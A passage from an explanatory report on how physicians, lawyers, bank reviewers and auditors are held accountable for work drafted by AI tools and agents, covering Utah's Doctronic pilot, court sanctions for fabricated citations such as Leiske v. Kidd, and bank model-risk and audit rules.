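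No published study appears to have measured whether these laws changed how long reviewers spend on a claim or how many claims insurers deny. In a January 2026 paper listed by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Michelle Mello and her colleagues wrote that insurers' and providers' own governance had not fully ensured that AI was used responsibly in utilization review. They listed the role of the "humans in the loop" among the concerns. A state could learn more by comparing review times and appeal results from before and after its law took effect.

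Medical boards may also look more closely at these decisions. According to Hooper Lundy's *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence*, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) approved a report in May 2026 about outside pressure on physicians' clinical judgement, and utilization review is one of its main subjects.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She calls this position a moral crumple zone, because the person absorbs blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on the operators, who had not realised that a valve was stuck open.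 The light on their control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close.

A physician who signs AI-drafted renewals could be in a similar position. She may not have chosen the agent, and her employer may set her pace. Public Citizen and its co-signers warn that institutional pressure to approve outputs quickly can reduce supervision to a rubber stamp. Even without that pressure, she may have too much to check. Ashoo cites a 2026 study in which evidence supported medical assessments by GPT-5 and two older models only 60% to 65% of the time.

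Ben Green, who studies technology policy, takes the objection further in a 2022 article on government algorithms. He reviewed 41 human-oversight policies and found that they generally rely on people for tasks that evidence suggests they do poorly, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that such policies can make matters worse, because the promise of oversight makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for it. He would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. Green wrote about government, but a hospital makes the same mistake when it buys an unreliable agent because "a physician will check it."

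Defenders of physician liability can reply that somebody needs a strong reason to refuse unsafe tools, and that the physician is well placed to refuse them because she knows the patient and sees the output. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should put the cost on whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply. Physicians who are liable can also put pressure on the developer, even if the developer might seem to be the one who should bear the cost under Calabresi's argument.

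Suppose an agent saves a clinic's physicians $700,000 worth of time a year but causes 20 injuries that cost $50,000 each, or $1 million in total. More careful review would cost $600,000 but save only $400,000 by preventing eight injuries. The developer could prevent 15 of the 20 injuries by spending $200,000. If only the physicians are liable, the agent leaves them $300,000 worse off, so they should refuse to use it until the developer fixes it. After the fix, injuries would cost $250,000 and the physicians would come out $450,000 ahead, so they could pay for the fix themselves.

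For this to work, physicians must know how many injuries the agent causes and be free to stop using it. A doctor who owns her practice can stop, though she may see too few cases to notice a pattern. An employed physician may be unable to notice a pattern or to stop. Her hospital chooses the tools and can compare results across thousands of patients, so it is usually better able to reject a harmful one. The reply is therefore a good argument for making somebody liable, but in a large hospital that should mainly be the hospital. Malpractice insurers could help small practices because they see claims from many clinics and can charge more to practices that use risky tools.

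Public Citizen and its co-signers also want boards to require records of when clinicians intervene or reject an AI's output. Such records would help show whether a physician had real control, but a physician who never overrides an agent may be careless or may just have a very good agent. A board could tell the difference more easily if it also knew how long she spent on each case and whether she caught errors planted to test her.

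### When no clinician reviews the case

In the last phase of Doctronic's agreement with Utah, no physician will review most prescription renewals before or after they go to the pharmacy, so there will be no reviewing physician to hold responsible for them. According to Stanford HAI, Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, which includes safety and privacy protections. That promise does not by itself stop an injured patient from suing.

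The patient would have few other people to sue. The physician who first prescribed the drug may not know about the renewal, because Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell her, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026). Doctronic does send the renewal to Surescripts, so a lawyer might argue that she should have seen it in the patient's medication history at the next visit. But she did not make the decision to renew. A physician who audits a sample of renewals has an even stronger defence if the sample did not include the patient's case.

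That leaves the company, Doctronic. Politico reported in January 2026 that it had taken out malpractice insurance covering the AI system, so there may be money to pay a claim. It is less clear what the patient would have to prove. A court might compare the AI with a competent physician, ask whether the company had been careful in building and testing it, or treat the software as a defective product. The State of Utah describes supervision, liability and any standard of care for AI as "unsettled" in its slides for the licensing board. In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive removes one of these doubts by treating software as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026.

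Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients rather than professionals meets the definition of a device, and legal scholars cited by Public Citizen argue that autonomous prescribing systems probably do too. The rest of the guidance focuses on tools for professionals and refers developers of patient software to older policies. In Utah's newer acne pilot, where an AI issues first prescriptions, doctors must still review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). A patient there would therefore at least have a physician to hold accountable.

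Doctronic's advertising could count against it in court. Managed Healthcare Executive found that the company's home page introduced the product as "your private and personal AI doctor". A company that presents its software as a doctor may struggle to persuade a jury that it should not have to meet a doctor's standard of care. But the AI has no licence for a board to suspend, so Utah's main leverage is its agreement with Doctronic. If Doctronic broke the terms, the state could resume enforcing its conduct laws.

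## How lawyers answer for AI work

An AI-drafted brief gets more hostile scrutiny than an AI-drafted prescription. Opposing lawyers want to find fault with it, a judge has to decide whether to rely on it, and both can look up the cases it cites. By late November 2026, one researcher had collected more than 2,300 court cases involving false AI-generated material. Medicine and finance appear to have no public record of failed checks on this scale. But lawyers also write advice and contracts that never reach a judge.

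### The duties behind a lawyer's signature

In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes a lawyer answerable for every brief she signs. By filing it, she certifies that she has made an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances" and believes that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims. Many state courts have a similar rule. Good faith alone does not protect her. In the federal courts of Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, for example, a judge can sanction a lawyer for carelessness without finding that she meant to mislead anyone.

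States can also discipline lawyers under rules of professional conduct, which most states adapt from an American Bar Association (ABA) model. Rule 1.1 requires competence. Rule 3.3 requires candour to the court, so a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of law and must correct any she has already made. A lawyer who files an invented case without looking it up has probably broken Rule 11. If she then learns that the case is invented and leaves it in her brief, she has probably broken Rule 3.3 as well.

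A firm's managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers (Rule 5.1) and its paralegals and other non-lawyers (Rule 5.3) behave as the rules require. They don't have to guarantee compliance, but a partner who lets juniors file AI-drafted briefs with no system for checking them could face discipline even if she never saw the faulty brief.

A patient who sues a physician has to prove an injury, but a judge can fine a lawyer for citing a fake case even if the other side spots it within days and the lawyer's client goes on to win.

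### How much checking is enough

The ABA said in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) that how much checking AI work needs depends on the tool and the task. It wrote that a tool designed for legal practice, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's experience with the tool gives her a reasonable basis to rely on it. Mississippi's bar copied this wording into its Ethics Opinion 267 and told lawyers to "trust but verify".

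National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) argues that this is unsafe. A lawyer who has never seen her research tool invent a case may feel entitled to check less, even though the supplier could have recently changed the model. The ABA described these tools as "a rapidly moving target" and cited the same evidence as Yuvaraj that legal research tools often produce false information.

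The criticism is slightly unfair, because Opinion 512 separately tells lawyers to review citations and analysis before submitting them to a court. Checking less also makes sense for a list of ideas that the lawyer will research anyway. If lawyers had to review everything in full, checking would use up the time that AI saves on more of their work, a problem called the verification-value paradox. The opinion is weak where it relies on a lawyer's experience, which seldom covers enough cases.

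Suppose a lawyer has looked up 50 of a tool's citations and found them all genuine. By the rule of three, she can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of the tool's citations are false. Even if the true rate is 1%, a brief with 25 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one false one, assuming errors are independent. To show that fewer than one such brief in 20 contains a false citation, she would need about 1,500 checked citations without an error, all from the same version of the tool.

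The ABA's example of contract review has the same problem. According to the opinion, a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts may not have to read them all if she first tests the tool on a smaller set and finds its summaries accurate. If she tests 50 contracts out of 1,000 and finds no mistakes, as many as 55 of the other 950 summaries could still be wrong. That may be acceptable for a rough survey of rents, but relying on the summaries would be reckless if one missed clause could let a major customer end its contract after a merger. National Law Review accepts such tests for a first pass, as long as they are recent and use the same tool and set of documents.

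In the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which replaced a 2023 version, the bar's ethics committee wrote that lawyers must review all AI output for accuracy, including its legal analysis, before submitting it to court, even if they are familiar with the tool. The committee also expects lawyers to reassess their tools periodically because suppliers update them. In its view, competence requires lawyers to keep control of strategy as well as remove invented cases. A lawyer who lets an agent choose which arguments to make could therefore fail this standard even after confirming every citation in the brief.

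### Supervising an agent

The California Supreme Court had asked for the update to cover agents. The committee's main principle is that more autonomy requires more oversight. A lawyer must not let an agent file documents, communicate with a court or make representations on her behalf. She must also limit which of the firm's files it can open, because an agent with access to everyone's email could reveal one client's secrets while working for another. Even with these limits, the lawyer still has to check the agent's output.

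Bars disagree more about which rule applies than about who is responsible. Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), published as Opinion 2026-01, holds that AI, including agents, creates no new ethical duties and only applies existing ones in a new setting. California's committee treats supervising an agent as part of the lawyer's own competence.

Oregon's bar takes a different approach in Formal Opinion 2026-208, which covers agents that talk to prospective clients on a firm's website. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, the bar applies Rule 5.3 by having the lawyer supervise the company that provides the agent, instead of treating the agent as an assistant.

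This makes sense because a lawyer can question a paralegal about a mistake and expect her to learn from it. An agent's account of its own work is poor evidence, and usually only the supplier can change how it behaves. Supervising the supplier might mean asking how it tests the agent, when it changes the model and what logs it keeps. But even a careful supplier's agent could tell an injured visitor that she has until March to sue when the deadline is in January. Oregon's bar therefore also expects lawyers to monitor the agent so that it does not promise results or appear to take somebody on as a client. Since the conversations happen in real time, most of that monitoring will come too late to help the visitor.

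The choice of rule could affect whether a lawyer is disciplined. Rule 5.3 asks for reasonable efforts, so a lawyer who chose the supplier carefully and read the transcripts might have a defence if the agent made a mistake. She would find it harder to defend a false brief in California, because the committee says a lawyer cannot delegate candour to AI.

### Leiske v. Kidd

A case in the Court of Chancery, which handles Delaware's corporate disputes, shows how a lawyer can remove fabricated quotations from a brief and still leave it false. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the plaintiffs wanted their legal fees paid in advance, and on 22 January 2026 they filed a brief that their lawyer had revised with generative AI. The judge, Will (2026), described what followed in an order of 1 July.

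Five days after the filing, the defendants pointed out invented citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had not verified the citations, attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief. The corrected brief still contained the false statements, but without quotation marks.

For example, the corrected brief still cited a 2002 case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that fiduciaries' financial interests almost always align with those of the organisations they serve. The case is real, but it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and contains no such principle. A clerk who checked only whether the case existed would have approved the citation.

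The correction also made the error harder to find. Anyone can search a judgment for a quoted sentence and see in a few seconds that it is missing, but a reader has to understand the case well enough to know that nothing in it supports a paraphrase.

The lawyer then complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court, and insisted that the cases were real and supported his arguments. Will replied that there is "nothing to negotiate or compromise" when a lawyer submits false citations. She held that he could not delegate his duty of inquiry to a paralegal, much less to an AI program. She ordered him to explain who had entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, and whether he had read the cases himself before filing the correction. She also ordered his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to produce its AI policies and explain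 why it should not share the blame.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in November, Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. The lawyer had chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of the tool, which the firm had not approved for general use. A junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked the citations, but he filed the brief without verifying them himself. Will didn't send him on an AI ethics course because the lawyer had already taken several and led the firm's own training. His case, like the trial of AI-trained physicians, shows that people who know about AI's mistakes can still miss them.

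The lawyer was hardly in a moral crumple zone, since he had picked the tool and decided how to use it. The paralegal he initially blamed was closer to being in one.

Under Delaware's Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. Will found such circumstances in the firm's policy, which required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and in the AI ethics training that more than 200 employees had completed. This decision rewards firms for adopting sensible policies, but gives them less reason to check whether anyone follows those policies. A firm could check by having a lawyer read the cases cited in a few randomly chosen filings each month.

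In a separate Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in Delaware who works with lawyers from elsewhere. He said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The judge thus did not excuse the violation because the filing arrived late. Sparing him the penalty seems fair to him, but local counsel who expect the same leniency may be less inclined to refuse a brief that arrives too late to check.

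### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps the best-known record of court cases involving AI-fabricated material. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that somebody relied on such material. With a few exceptions, he leaves out allegations made only by an opponent. He does not claim to count all fake citations.

The database held about 712 decisions in December 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But new cases have started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline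 to better AI tools and does not consider hallucinations a major problem. He has developed an automated citation checker, so he has some stake in the problem being seen as technical.

The fall may be smaller than it looks. The database grew by 736 cases between 9 June and 23 November, but the quarterly figures imply only about 590 decisions in that period. The other 140 or so were presumably older decisions that Charlotin found late, and he will probably find more from recent months too. Judges also take time to rule, so the latest decisions partly reflect last winter's tools and habits. The November sanction in *Leiske*, for example, was for a brief from January.

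Most of the people in these cases are not lawyers. Vaquill AI, a company that analysed the database on 12 October, counted 1,492 American entries, of which 587, or 39%, named a lawyer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put the share at about 40% in June. In February, a federal appeals court cited the database as listing 239 cases involving American lawyers, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). The counts of 239 and 587 may use different definitions, but the number has clearly risen a great deal.

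*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's own collection, reached 100 entries in October. People representing themselves account for 64% of them and lawyers for 18%; the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, so his figures aren't directly comparable with Charlotin's. Nearly half of the entries come from employment tribunals and first-tier tribunals, where many people appear without a lawyer. This may help explain the lower share of lawyers.

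Neither collection shows that lawyers are more careful than other people. To compare the two groups, researchers would need to know how many AI-assisted documents each filed.

### Whether sanctions work

Court sanctions are a more realistic test of accountability than laboratory studies, but the number of recorded cases doesn't show whether sanctions deter careless filing. Let *N* be the number of documents filed in court, *u* the share written with AI, *f* the share of those that contain false authority, and *d* the chance that somebody notices and the judge writes about it. Then

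recorded cases = *N* × *u* × *f* × *d*

Sanctions work if they make lawyers check, which lowers *f*, though they could also frighten lawyers away from AI, which would lower *u*. Better tools also lower *f*. In 2025, recorded cases may have risen sharply because more lawyers were using AI or because judges had learned what to look for, even if each lawyer was becoming more careful. The 19% fall in recorded cases between the first and third quarters of 2026 is just as ambiguous. If AI use grew by half in that period (an invented figure), *f* × *d* must have fallen by 46%. Lawyers may have checked more, tools may have improved, or judges may have tired of writing about the problem.

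The missing denominator is *N* × *u*, the number of AI-assisted filings. Brinsa describes a Stanford study that estimates part of it from 127,518 complaints in four county courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of lawyers' complaints with signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. If other courts saw similar growth, greater use could explain much of the earlier rise in cases. But complaints usually cite less case law than briefs do. AI detectors are also fragile, and changing the threshold on one detector raised the share of complaints it flagged from roughly 10% to roughly 98%.

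Even a perfect count of AI use would not separate *f* from *d*, because nobody knows how many false citations go unnoticed. Scientific publishing has a better approach. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references in 2025 papers were hallucinated. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them.

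Researchers could draw, say, 2,000 lawyer-signed briefs at random from court records each quarter and check that every cited case exists. If 1% of the briefs contained a fake case, they would find about 20 such briefs, enough to put the true rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. They could then see whether the rate fell faster in courts that imposed heavy sanctions than in courts that only gave warnings. Checking whether real cases support the arguments would take experts much longer, so that sample would need to be smaller.

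The size of the penalties gives some indication of how strongly they should deter lawyers. In *Gardner v. Combs* (2025), a federal court listed earlier AI cases in which fines ranged from $1,000 to $6,000. Some judges only warn the lawyer, as Choe-Groves (2026) did in a Delaware federal case in August. At the other extreme, a New York judge ended the case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

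Suppose a lawyer whose time is worth $500 an hour needs five minutes to check each of 25 citations. Checking them all costs her about $1,040. If an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing a fake case, and the court has a 50% chance of noticing it, a $2,500 fine costs her $125 on average. The fine would have to exceed about $21,000 for it alone to make checking worthwhile.

These inputs are invented. The fine is often the smallest part of the penalty. A published opinion that names a lawyer can drive clients away for years, and a bar may restrict her practice. After an Australian lawyer filed an AI-generated list of cases without checking it, regulators barred him from running his own practice and put him under supervision for two years, according to Charlotin. California lets lawyers bill clients for the time they spend reviewing AI output, so the client may pay for the checking, but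 a lawyer on a fixed fee has more to gain from skipping it.

Some lawyers are careless even after an opponent or a court has caught them. The lawyer in *Leiske* is one example. Masnick reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake and did not tell the court that he had used AI. The Justice Department's internal investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. These are the worst examples, and a lawyer who corrects a brief properly is unlikely to make the news.

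Warnings have had mixed results in England too. In June 2025, the High Court warned in *Ayinde v Haringey* that lawyers who cite fake cases could face contempt proceedings. A year later, the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, had to explain how two fake cases got into its submissions to the High Court, according to LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026).

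### Errors that never reach a judge

Courts expose fake citations because they are public and easy to prove, and because the other side gains by reporting them. Few other legal mistakes have all three features.

| Error | Who could notice it | Why it may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Real case, wrongly described | Opponent or judge | Somebody has to read the case |
| Strong argument left out of a brief | Opponent | Silence helps the opponent's client |
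| Weak clause in a contract | The other party's lawyer | The other party benefits from the clause |
| Wrong advice in a letter | The client | The client hired a lawyer because she couldn't judge it herself |

Even opposing lawyers who look for mistakes report only some of them. In one case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where a motion misused authorities, for instance by misquoting them or citing them for claims they did not support. The opposing lawyers flagged one. They may have noticed others and decided they weren't worth mentioning, but a judge who relied on them to find the errors would have missed the other seven.

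A judge who misses a false description of a case may repeat it in a ruling, where other lawyers can find it and cite it in good faith. A New York bill introduced in November 2026 would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use materially fabricated authority. Brinsa reports that the bill covers false descriptions of real cases as well as invented cases.

No judge reads legal advice or contracts unless a dispute arises. Confidentiality keeps most of this work from outsiders, including researchers who might want to count its errors. If an AI agent drafts a lease without a clause the tenant needed, the landlord's lawyer has no duty to point out the omission and good reason not to.

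A client who discovers a mistake must still show that it harmed her. If her lawyer lost a lawsuit by leaving out an argument, she must usually prove that she would have won with it, which means retrying the first case as part of the second. Many clients will decide that this costs more than they could recover. Bad advice could therefore be increasing while fake citations decline, and Charlotin's database would not show it.

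## How financial firms and auditors answer for AI work

A bank has to arrange its own checks on a credit memo because no opposing lawyer will read it. The borrower wants the money, and the officer who brought in the business usually wants to lend it. One employee therefore prepares the memo and another approves it, while specialists outside the lending team test the models it relies on. Auditors later examine the accounts that include the loan, and if the bank is listed, its top executives certify them.

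Suppose a company that makes shop fittings asks a listed American bank for a two-year loan. The bank's agent reads the company's accounts and reports earnings of $1.5 million against loan payments of $1 million a year, a coverage ratio of 1.5. The bank requires at least 1.25, so the agent recommends approval. But $600,000 of the earnings came from selling a warehouse. Without that sale, the ratio is 0.9, too low to cover the payments. One customer also accounts for 40% of the company's sales, and the agent never opened a letter showing that this customer's contract ends in seven months.

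### The analyst and the approver

Under what bankers call the four-eyes principle, one person prepares the work and another approves it. This deters fraud, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and it gives the bank a second chance to find a mistake if the approver checks the work.

An analyst who calculated the ratio by hand would have had the accounts open and probably seen the note about the warehouse. When an agent writes the memo, the analyst becomes its first reviewer. The bank still has two people working on the loan, but it's possible that neither has read the accounts. If the analyst checks only the arithmetic, she will confirm that 1.5 divided by 1 is 1.5 but won't see the note.

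The approver typically has more experience but less time and fewer documents. If the memo includes the previous year's figures, she may notice that earnings rose by two-thirds while sales were flat, and ask why. She may also ask who buys the shop fittings. Nothing in the memo would prompt that question, so the bank depends on her knowing the trade.

### Effective challenge

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a faulty model or misusing a sound one. The guidance, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, centered on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. These people needed the right incentives, competence and influence.

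The agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes effective challenge as "the critical analysis conducted by objective experts" who evaluate model risk and bring about changes, from a model's development to its monitoring in use. These experts need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation, which tests whether a model performs as expected, depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank is organised. This is sensible because a separate department can still do poor work, but an examiner can check a department's separation much more easily than its rigour.

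Expertise, independence and influence are a useful test for anyone who reviews an AI agent's work. A junior analyst may lack the expertise to doubt a ratio the agent calculated. A loan officer who earns a bonus on new lending is not independent. A small bank that rents its agent from a large supplier may have nobody with enough influence to change it.

However, the agencies left generative AI and agents out of the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect each bank to decide through its own risk management what controls such tools need. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

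If the bank uses a statistical model to estimate the chance of default for the credit memo, the exclusion means that the guidance covers the model but not the agent that supplies it with the ratio. A validator could confirm that the model handles a ratio of 1.5 correctly without checking whether 1.5 was right. A careful validator would also check the ratio, because the guidance lists the quality of inputs among the sources of a model's risk.

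### What a validator can find

A validator works on many files at once, so she can see patterns that the analyst and the approver can't. Suppose 5% of the bank's borrowers sold property last year, and the agent wrongly counts the proceeds as ordinary earnings in 40% of those cases. In a test on 200 old files, about ten would include a property sale, and the agent would get about four wrong. If it made no other mistakes, it would still score 98%, so the validator would find the fault only if she sorted the errors by cause. She could then have the software list every property sale for the analyst to check.

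Without that correction, a bank with 6,000 business loans averaging $1 million would have about 120 memos with the same mistake, covering $120 million of lending. The bank would find some of these mistakes from repayment records, but only late and only for loans it made. The validator would probably not stop the loan to the shop-fitting company, because she tests the agent before the bank adopts it and periodically afterwards.

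Agents are also harder to validate than older models because they can give different answers to the same question, so a validator would need to run each file several times. Under the revised guidance, banks should validate and monitor suppliers' models even when they can't see the code or the data, which would be good advice for agents too.

### Supervisors' newer guidance on agents

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the revised guidance, said the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including agents. On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for its examiners that does cover agents and lists credit decisions among their uses. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

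The OCC (2026) framework suggests that a bank could apply stricter controls to agents whose failure could cause more harm. It advises classifying an agent by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank gives it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

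This is mostly sound, but it could lead a bank to underestimate the risk of an agent that writes credit memos. The agent only drafts an internal document and moves no money, but if approvers accept nearly everything it recommends, it is in effect deciding who gets a loan. An examiner could check for this by asking how often approvers change or reject a memo and which documents they opened before deciding.

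According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the agent and can intervene in practice. The level of human involvement may depend on the volume of work and on whether the bank can reverse the action. Loans are hard to reverse, which favours approval beforehand. The law firm notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a footnote describes it as "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human" without naming the person.

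*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators supervise about 79% of American banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI. State attorneys general want Congress to go further. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance.

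### The auditor

The bank's outside auditor arrives months after the loan. She has to judge whether the accounts as a whole are free of material misstatement, including the allowance the bank sets aside for loans that may not be repaid. She doesn't have to decide whether each loan was wise. If she drew 60 of the 6,000 loans at random, the loan to the shop-fitting company would have a 1% chance of being picked. Auditors usually concentrate on large and risky loans, and the mistaken ratio makes this one look safe, so its chance is even lower.

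The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its supervision standard, AS 1201, makes the partner in charge responsible for the audit and for supervising the team. The partner must supervise more closely where the risk of misstatement is greater or the staff are less skilled. The PCAOB wrote the standard with human assistants in mind. An auditor who uses an agent would presumably have to treat its output as her own work, which the partner would then review.

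The PCAOB has also changed its standards on evidence. Its *Amendments Related to Certain Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* covers "technology-assisted analysis", in which auditors use software to analyse electronic information. The changes apply to financial years beginning after 15 December 2025, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Clarifies Requirements Related to Use of Technology-Assisted Analysis* (2024), so auditors of most companies will complete their first full audits under them in early 2027.

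One change requires an auditor to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and gave to the auditor, such as the borrower's accounts behind the credit memo. If the bank hands over only the figures that its agent extracted from those accounts, the auditor should ask what the agent changed or left out. Comparing the figures with the original accounts would reveal the warehouse.

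Other changes cover how auditors use the results of a scan. Software can examine all 6,000 loans instead of 60 and flag, say, 400 for unusual jumps in earnings. The PCAOB now specifies what auditors should consider when they investigate flagged items. It also requires auditors who use one procedure for several purposes to achieve each purpose. A scan that helps an auditor decide where to look therefore does not automatically count as evidence that the loans are sound.

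### Executives who certify the accounts

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material false statements and fairly presents the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's controls over its reporting and certify that they have evaluated them. Under section 906, an executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification is wilful, the limits are 20 years and $5 million.

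The phrase "to their knowledge" narrows this duty. An executive who did not know about the agent's mistake with property sales has not knowingly certified anything false, and a single bad loan would rarely be material to a large bank. Her certification of the bank's controls is more likely to matter. If the mistake made the bank's allowance too small, investigators could ask what evidence she had that anyone checked the agent's figures. In many companies, her evidence would be certificates from the managers below her, who may have relied on the memos.

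In the United Kingdom, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires banks to document what each senior manager is responsible for. If a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise her personally, even if she did not know about the breach, but they must show that she did not take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in her position. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, in force since May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital, a named senior manager should also take overall responsibility for managing that risk.

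A 2023 case about an ordinary computer system suggests what "reasonable steps" could mean for agents. The authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620 over a 2018 move to new systems that left many customers unable to use their accounts. It found, among other things, that he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A senior manager who accepts a supplier's word that its agent is accurate would be taking a similar risk. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need about AI.

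### Four reviewers with one summary

Of the reviewers, only the analyst and the approver can stop the loan to the shop-fitting company before the bank pays it out. Each reviewer can see different errors.

| Error | Analyst | Approver | Model validator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure copied wrongly | If she opens the accounts | Rarely | As an error rate in tests | If she samples the loan |
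| Warehouse sale counted as earnings | If she opens the accounts | If the jump in earnings looks odd | If she sorts errors by cause | If she compares the original accounts |
| Main customer may leave | If she reads the letter | If she asks about customers | Unlikely | Perhaps, once the customer has left |
| Same mistake in 120 memos | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, with enough test files | Possibly, with a scan of all loans |

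These conditions mostly depend on someone looking beyond the agent's summary. The warehouse sale shows up in the summary as a jump in earnings, but nothing there points to the customer's letter, so reviewers who read only the summary will all miss it.

Suppose each reviewer catches half of all errors. If *n* reviewers work independently from the original documents, the share of errors that escapes is 0.5ⁿ. Now suppose they all read the same summary, in which only a share *v* of the errors leaves any trace. To catch half of all errors, each must catch 0.5/*v* of the visible ones, and the share that escapes is

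(1 − *v*) + *v*(1 − 0.5/*v*)ⁿ

If *v* is 60%, the results for 100 flawed memos are as follows.

| Reviewers | Errors that escape, independent review | Errors that escape, shared summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 42 |
| 3 | 13 | 40 |
| 4 | 6 | 40 |

When all the reviewers work from the same summary, the third and fourth add almost nothing, because 40 errors can't be detected from it. If the fourth reviewer worked from the borrower's documents and still caught half the errors, only 20 would escape. A bank that has time for only one thorough reading of the documents would do better to assign it to one reviewer than to have more people sign the memo.

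The calculation makes both arrangements look better than they are, since real reviewers look for different things and two of the four may never see a particular memo. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve addresses the danger of a shared source by telling banks to consider the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions. This advice does not formally cover agents, though it would suit them well.

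### Supervision at brokerage firms

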